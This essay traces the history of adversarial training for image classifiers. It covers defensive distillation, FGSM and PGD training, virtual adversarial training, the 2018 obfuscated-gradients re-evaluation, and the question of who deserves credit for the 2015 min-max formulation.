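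The best-known defense of 2016 was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues also posted in November 2015. It trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. During training, both networks divide their raw class scores by a "temperature", say 100, before turning them into probabilities. After training, the second network runs without the division.

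Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 300 points. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces the lead to 3, which gives the correct class a probability of 95%. Without the division, the other class gets a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so it gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut their attack's success rate from about 95% to under 0.5% on one network.

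Defensive distillation did not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker can divide the network's scores by 100, as in training, before computing the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner broke the defense in 2016 with a similar adjustment.

In his talk slides, Mądry presents this as one of two rounds in an "arms race" between attacks and defenses. The other round began with the FGSM attack. Defenders responded with feature squeezing, which coarsens or blurs an image and checks whether the network's answer changes, and with combinations of defenses. Attackers then beat both by adapting their optimization to the defense.

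Adversarial training was a smaller line of work with a mixed record. Shaham and colleagues cite a 2015 study of music classifiers by Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, in which adding adversarial examples to the training set did not make the classifiers more resistant to them. On large image collections, researchers used one-step attacks because they were fast. These attacks were still useful in 2017, when Tramèr and colleagues won the first round of the NIPS competition on defenses with a network trained partly on one-step examples made for other networks. That result applies to attackers who lacked access to the network's own gradients, the setting in which the method was strongest.

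### Who read the 2015 papers?

In their acknowledgments, Huang and colleagues thank Ian Goodfellow for discussions. A year later, Goodfellow co-authored Kurakin's ImageNet study, which considered Huang's fully adversarial batches. In January 2016, Ororbia and colleagues discussed Huang's algorithm as a special case of their own gradient penalty. Both groups treated Huang's paper as a source of training recipes, and neither examined how close a training attack comes to the true maximum in the paper's objective.

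Huang's and Shaham's 2015 papers both cite virtual adversarial training, but neither cites the other, which is unsurprising for preprints from the same month. As a result, a reader of one would not learn from it that a second group had arrived at the same formula.

### A justification without a new procedure

The 2015 papers gave practitioners who already trained on FGSM examples little reason to change their methods, because the papers' max-norm perturbation was the same as FGSM. The main practical change was to drop the clean images from each batch, which Nøkland had already suggested.

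This is probably the largest part of the answer, but it is incomplete. PGD training is also a small change to the code, since it repeats the FGSM step and adds a projection. If the objective was to minimize the loss at the worst input, searching harder for that input was the obvious next experiment.

The three groups seem to have ruled it out as too difficult. Lyu and colleagues went furthest, arguing that an exact solution was hard to obtain even for linear regression, where the adversary has to maximize

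‖t − Θ(x + δ)‖

Here t is the list of targets and Θ is the matrix of weights. They were right that this means maximizing a convex function, which is hard in general, but the problem is tractable under the Euclidean norm, which they preferred. With a single target, the adversary adds ε times the length of the weights to the error, as in the earlier least-squares example. With several targets, the adversary maximizes a quadratic function over a ball, which numerical analysts had known how to do since the 1980s.

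Lyu and colleagues also worried that the outer minimization would become non-convex. It does in their linearized version, but the exact version stays convex because the error is a convex function of Θ for each fixed δ, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

For a network, the inner problem is intractable in the worst case, but nobody had measured how far a few gradient steps fell short in practice. Later measurements were encouraging. The 2015 papers took the closed-form step as the solution, though it could also have been the first step of a search.

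### A budget tuned for test accuracy

Two of the three papers focused at least as much on accuracy on ordinary images as on security. In their abstract, Lyu and colleagues claim the best accuracy on MNIST without data augmentation. They also emphasized that a network with old-fashioned sigmoid units made 93 errors with their method, one fewer than a maxout network with dropout.

The goal also determined the choice of ε. Lyu and colleagues tried Euclidean budgets of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on MNIST and chose 1 based on performance on held-out data. For the max norm, they found 0.1 worked better than 0.25 on a convolutional network. Huang and colleagues likewise described the budget as a hyperparameter that "needs to be tuned".

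Tuning the budget makes sense if the adversary is meant to improve test accuracy. But tuning tends to select small budgets, because large ones reduce clean accuracy. A Euclidean budget of 1 on MNIST is one-seventh the length of an FGSM step of 0.25 per pixel. If the defender chooses the budget after seeing the results, it also no longer describes what the network is supposed to withstand, and two defenses with different budgets have no common target.

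Huang's paper does not fit this explanation well, because robustness was its main goal. Two versions of the paper report different effects on clean accuracy. In one, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowers clean accuracy from 87.8% to 83.8% while raising accuracy under the class-based attack from 28.2% to 52.0%. In the other, both measures improve. This discrepancy gave readers who wanted better test accuracy reason to hesitate, but either version should have interested those who wanted robustness.

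### Virtual adversarial training, the method that spread

Virtual adversarial training makes a good comparison because it came out in the same year, used a worst-case perturbation and was aimed entirely at better generalization. Its objective adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

λ · average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for input x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ:

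KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

The min-max objective of Huang and colleagues compares the network's answer at x + δ with the correct label, whereas the new penalty compares it with the network's own answer at x and so needs no label. The penalty is zero when the two answers are the same and positive otherwise.

This changes the inner maximization. At δ = 0 the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero in every direction and an FGSM step has no gradient to follow. Miyato and colleagues used the second-order term instead:

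KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to δ. The best δ points in the direction that H stretches most. Power iteration finds this direction by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by H. The algorithm never has to build H, because the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance from x, in the direction of a vector d, is approximately a multiple of Hd. In practice one multiplication is often enough.

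For the logistic regression used earlier, with weights w = (2, −1), one multiplication by H gives the exact direction, because H equals c(1 − c)wwᵀ, where c is the probability of one of the two classes, and so turns almost any starting vector into a multiple of w. At the input (1, 0.5), with a Euclidean budget of 0.25, the formula gives a divergence of 0.023 whether δ points towards the decision boundary or away from it, because the second-order term is the same in both directions. The actual divergence is 0.026 towards the boundary and 0.021 away from it.

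If the network misclassifies x, the penalty encourages it to give the same wrong answer to everything nearby, which is a weakness in a defense. But the penalty does not use labels, so training can include unlabeled images. That made the method useful for semi-supervised learning, where most examples have no labels. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow extended it to text in 2016 by perturbing the lists of numbers that represent words. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues included it among the standard methods in their comparison of semi-supervised techniques.

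Miyato's worst-case method spread despite its focus on generalization. Unlike the methods in the three November papers, it had a use for which the existing tools were weak, which was learning from few labels. With 50,000 labeled images and dropout, the November methods prevented perhaps a few dozen errors on the test set. There was more to gain when labels were few, which fits the later finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training improves clean accuracy mainly when data is scarce.

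Researchers later used the penalty for robustness too. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined it with a multi-step inner maximization in TRADES, which became one of the main alternatives to PGD training.

### Did the venue matter?

Virtual adversarial training appeared at ICLR and Huang's paper did not, so visibility could explain their different outcomes. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the venue, because virtual adversarial training also did something new and its authors kept developing it for years.

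Other evidence counts against venue as the main cause. PGD training attracted attackers in 2017 through a preprint and a public contest, before it was presented at a conference. Huang's paper also reached researchers at Google who were running the largest adversarial training experiments of the time. An ICLR acceptance would have brought it more readers, but the Google researchers already had the formula, the experience and the computers, and they did not pursue the paper's central question either.

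Nor was missing code the obstacle. Huang's and Shaham's groups both published theirs.

### No common test

Someone choosing between defensive distillation and Huang's method in early 2016 would have found results that were barely comparable, because the two defenses were tested against different attacks. Distillation looked much better because it had cut an attack's success rate to under 0.5%, while Huang's two-layer MNIST network still made errors on 14% of images under attack. But Papernot's attack changed a limited number of pixels by large amounts, whereas Huang's perturbed the whole image within a limit on Euclidean distance.

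In 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a paper introducing a stronger family of attacks. Carlini recalls that many earlier papers either didn't define a "close" image or used odd measures of distance, and he thinks the 2016 paper helped make norm-bounded perturbations the usual way to pose the problem. Its attacks covered the common distance measures and succeeded on every image he and Wagner tried, whether or not the network had been trained with distillation.

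Strong attacks were available all along, which is a problem for this explanation. Szegedy and colleagues had used a multi-step optimizer in 2013, and DeepFool came out in the same month as the three papers. Researchers could have agreed on a budget and run one of these attacks against every defense.

A common test with a stronger attack would have exposed the weakness of one-step training at large budgets, and it might have made the 2015 algorithms look worse. It would have favored the min-max view only if someone had also trained networks against that attack. Mądry's slides describe the connection between attack and defense as a "duality", meaning that anyone who can reliably attack a network can also reliably defend it. This follows from the min-max objective, where a better attack is a better solution to the inner maximization. People who thought of adversarial training as adding difficult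 examples to the data had less reason to expect this connection.

### Computing power and network size

Multi-step training took a lot of computation, and it could fail altogether on small networks. In his slides, Mądry attributes most of the puzzling results in earlier work to weak optimization or too little network capacity. A group that tried PGD training on a very small network would probably have concluded that it did not work. Kurakin and colleagues' failed attempt on ImageNet may have been an example of this.

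The 2015 groups also had limited resources. Huang and colleagues did not have time to train on their stronger attack, and they thank a colleague for access to his graphics processors.

On CIFAR-10, limited compute and network capacity may have been barriers in November 2015. Mądry and colleagues used a widened residual network, and residual networks were first published a month after the three papers. But these barriers mostly don't explain the lack of change on MNIST. Shaham's network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, as did the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. The later network had a larger fully connected layer, with 1,024 units instead of 200, but this was easily feasible in 2015. Even if adversarial training took 41 times as long as ordinary training, a network that normally trains in five minutes would take about three and a half hours.

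Shaham's group could very likely have trained a network on MNIST that withstood multi-step attacks, but it had no reason to try a longer search and no test that would have shown the difference.

### The 2018 re-evaluation

At the end of 2017, PGD training was still one of many proposed defenses, and several competitors reported higher accuracy under attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) changed that by attacking the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed to resist an adversary with full access to the network but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

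Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defense can spoil the gradient, and each has its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defense includes a step with no useful slope. If it rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, for example, moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 changes nothing, so the slope is zero. The attacker keeps the rounding when running the network forward, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.
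- **Random gradients.** The defense changes the input or the network at random, so each gradient is right for only one random draw. The attacker averages gradients over many draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defense passes the input through a very long computation, such as repeated optimization, in which the slope shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid the long computation.

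PGD training has none of these components for an attacker to bypass. Its accuracy under the new attacks was 47% on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255, close to the published figure. Four other defenses tested on the same dataset at the same budget had accuracies between 0% and 9%. The only other defense that did not rely on obfuscated gradients was cascade adversarial training, which had 15% accuracy at about half the budget.

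One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones. Its creators had combined it with adversarial training. Under the new attack, the combination was less robust than PGD training without the encoding, so the encoding had weakened the network while making it harder to attack with standard tools.

The research institute RBC Borealis (2018) reported from the conference that seven of eight defense papers had been broken before it started. The institute concluded that heuristic defenses without theoretical guarantees are unreliable. But PGD training is also a heuristic, because PGD may miss the true maximum. It survived because the networks had been trained and tested against a strong attack at a stated budget, and because their robustness did not depend on making the gradient useless.

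Athalye and colleagues noted remaining problems with adversarial training. It was hard to carry out on ImageNet, and training against max-norm perturbations gave only limited protection under other distance measures. Still, researchers now had one defense whose published robustness figure was roughly accurate, and later work could use it as a baseline.

This is also the best evidence on what the 2015 papers lacked. The same re-evaluation would probably have shown that FGSM training performed poorly at this budget, and the min-max objective alone would not have prevented that.

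### Who gets the credit for the min-max view?

All three 2015 papers partly credit the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Huang and colleagues write that it had already discussed a min-max formulation, emphasizing its regularizing effect for logistic regression, and they call their own setting more general. Shaham and colleagues say they want to make the 2014 paper's min-max interpretation rigorous. Lyu and colleagues start from the "worst-case perturbation", which they attribute to the same paper.

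Mądry has openly acknowledged the 2015 work. His slides list Huang and Shaham after "Also see" directly below the objective. They omit Lyu, whom Mądry and colleagues cite in the conference version of the 2017 paper.

Later authors have been less consistent in how they tell this history. Tramèr and colleagues introduce the min-max interpretation of adversarial training through the 2017 paper. Robey and colleagues cite Huang's work but place it after Mądry's. Some histories start with a 2004 paper in which Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

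Part of the confusion is that "adversarial training" can refer to an objective, an algorithm or a result. The three papers of November 2015 are the right citation for the objective as applied to neural networks with a general loss, alongside the older work on robust optimization. The algorithm has several sources, since FGSM training dates from 2014 and Kurakin and colleagues had already tried training on multi-step examples in 2016. The 2017 paper contributed the evidence that a multi-step search solves the inner problem well enough to train a network that keeps much of its accuracy under strong attacks. Citing it for the formula alone credits the wrong paper, but the mistake is understandable because the 2017 paper was the first to show that the formula was worth using.
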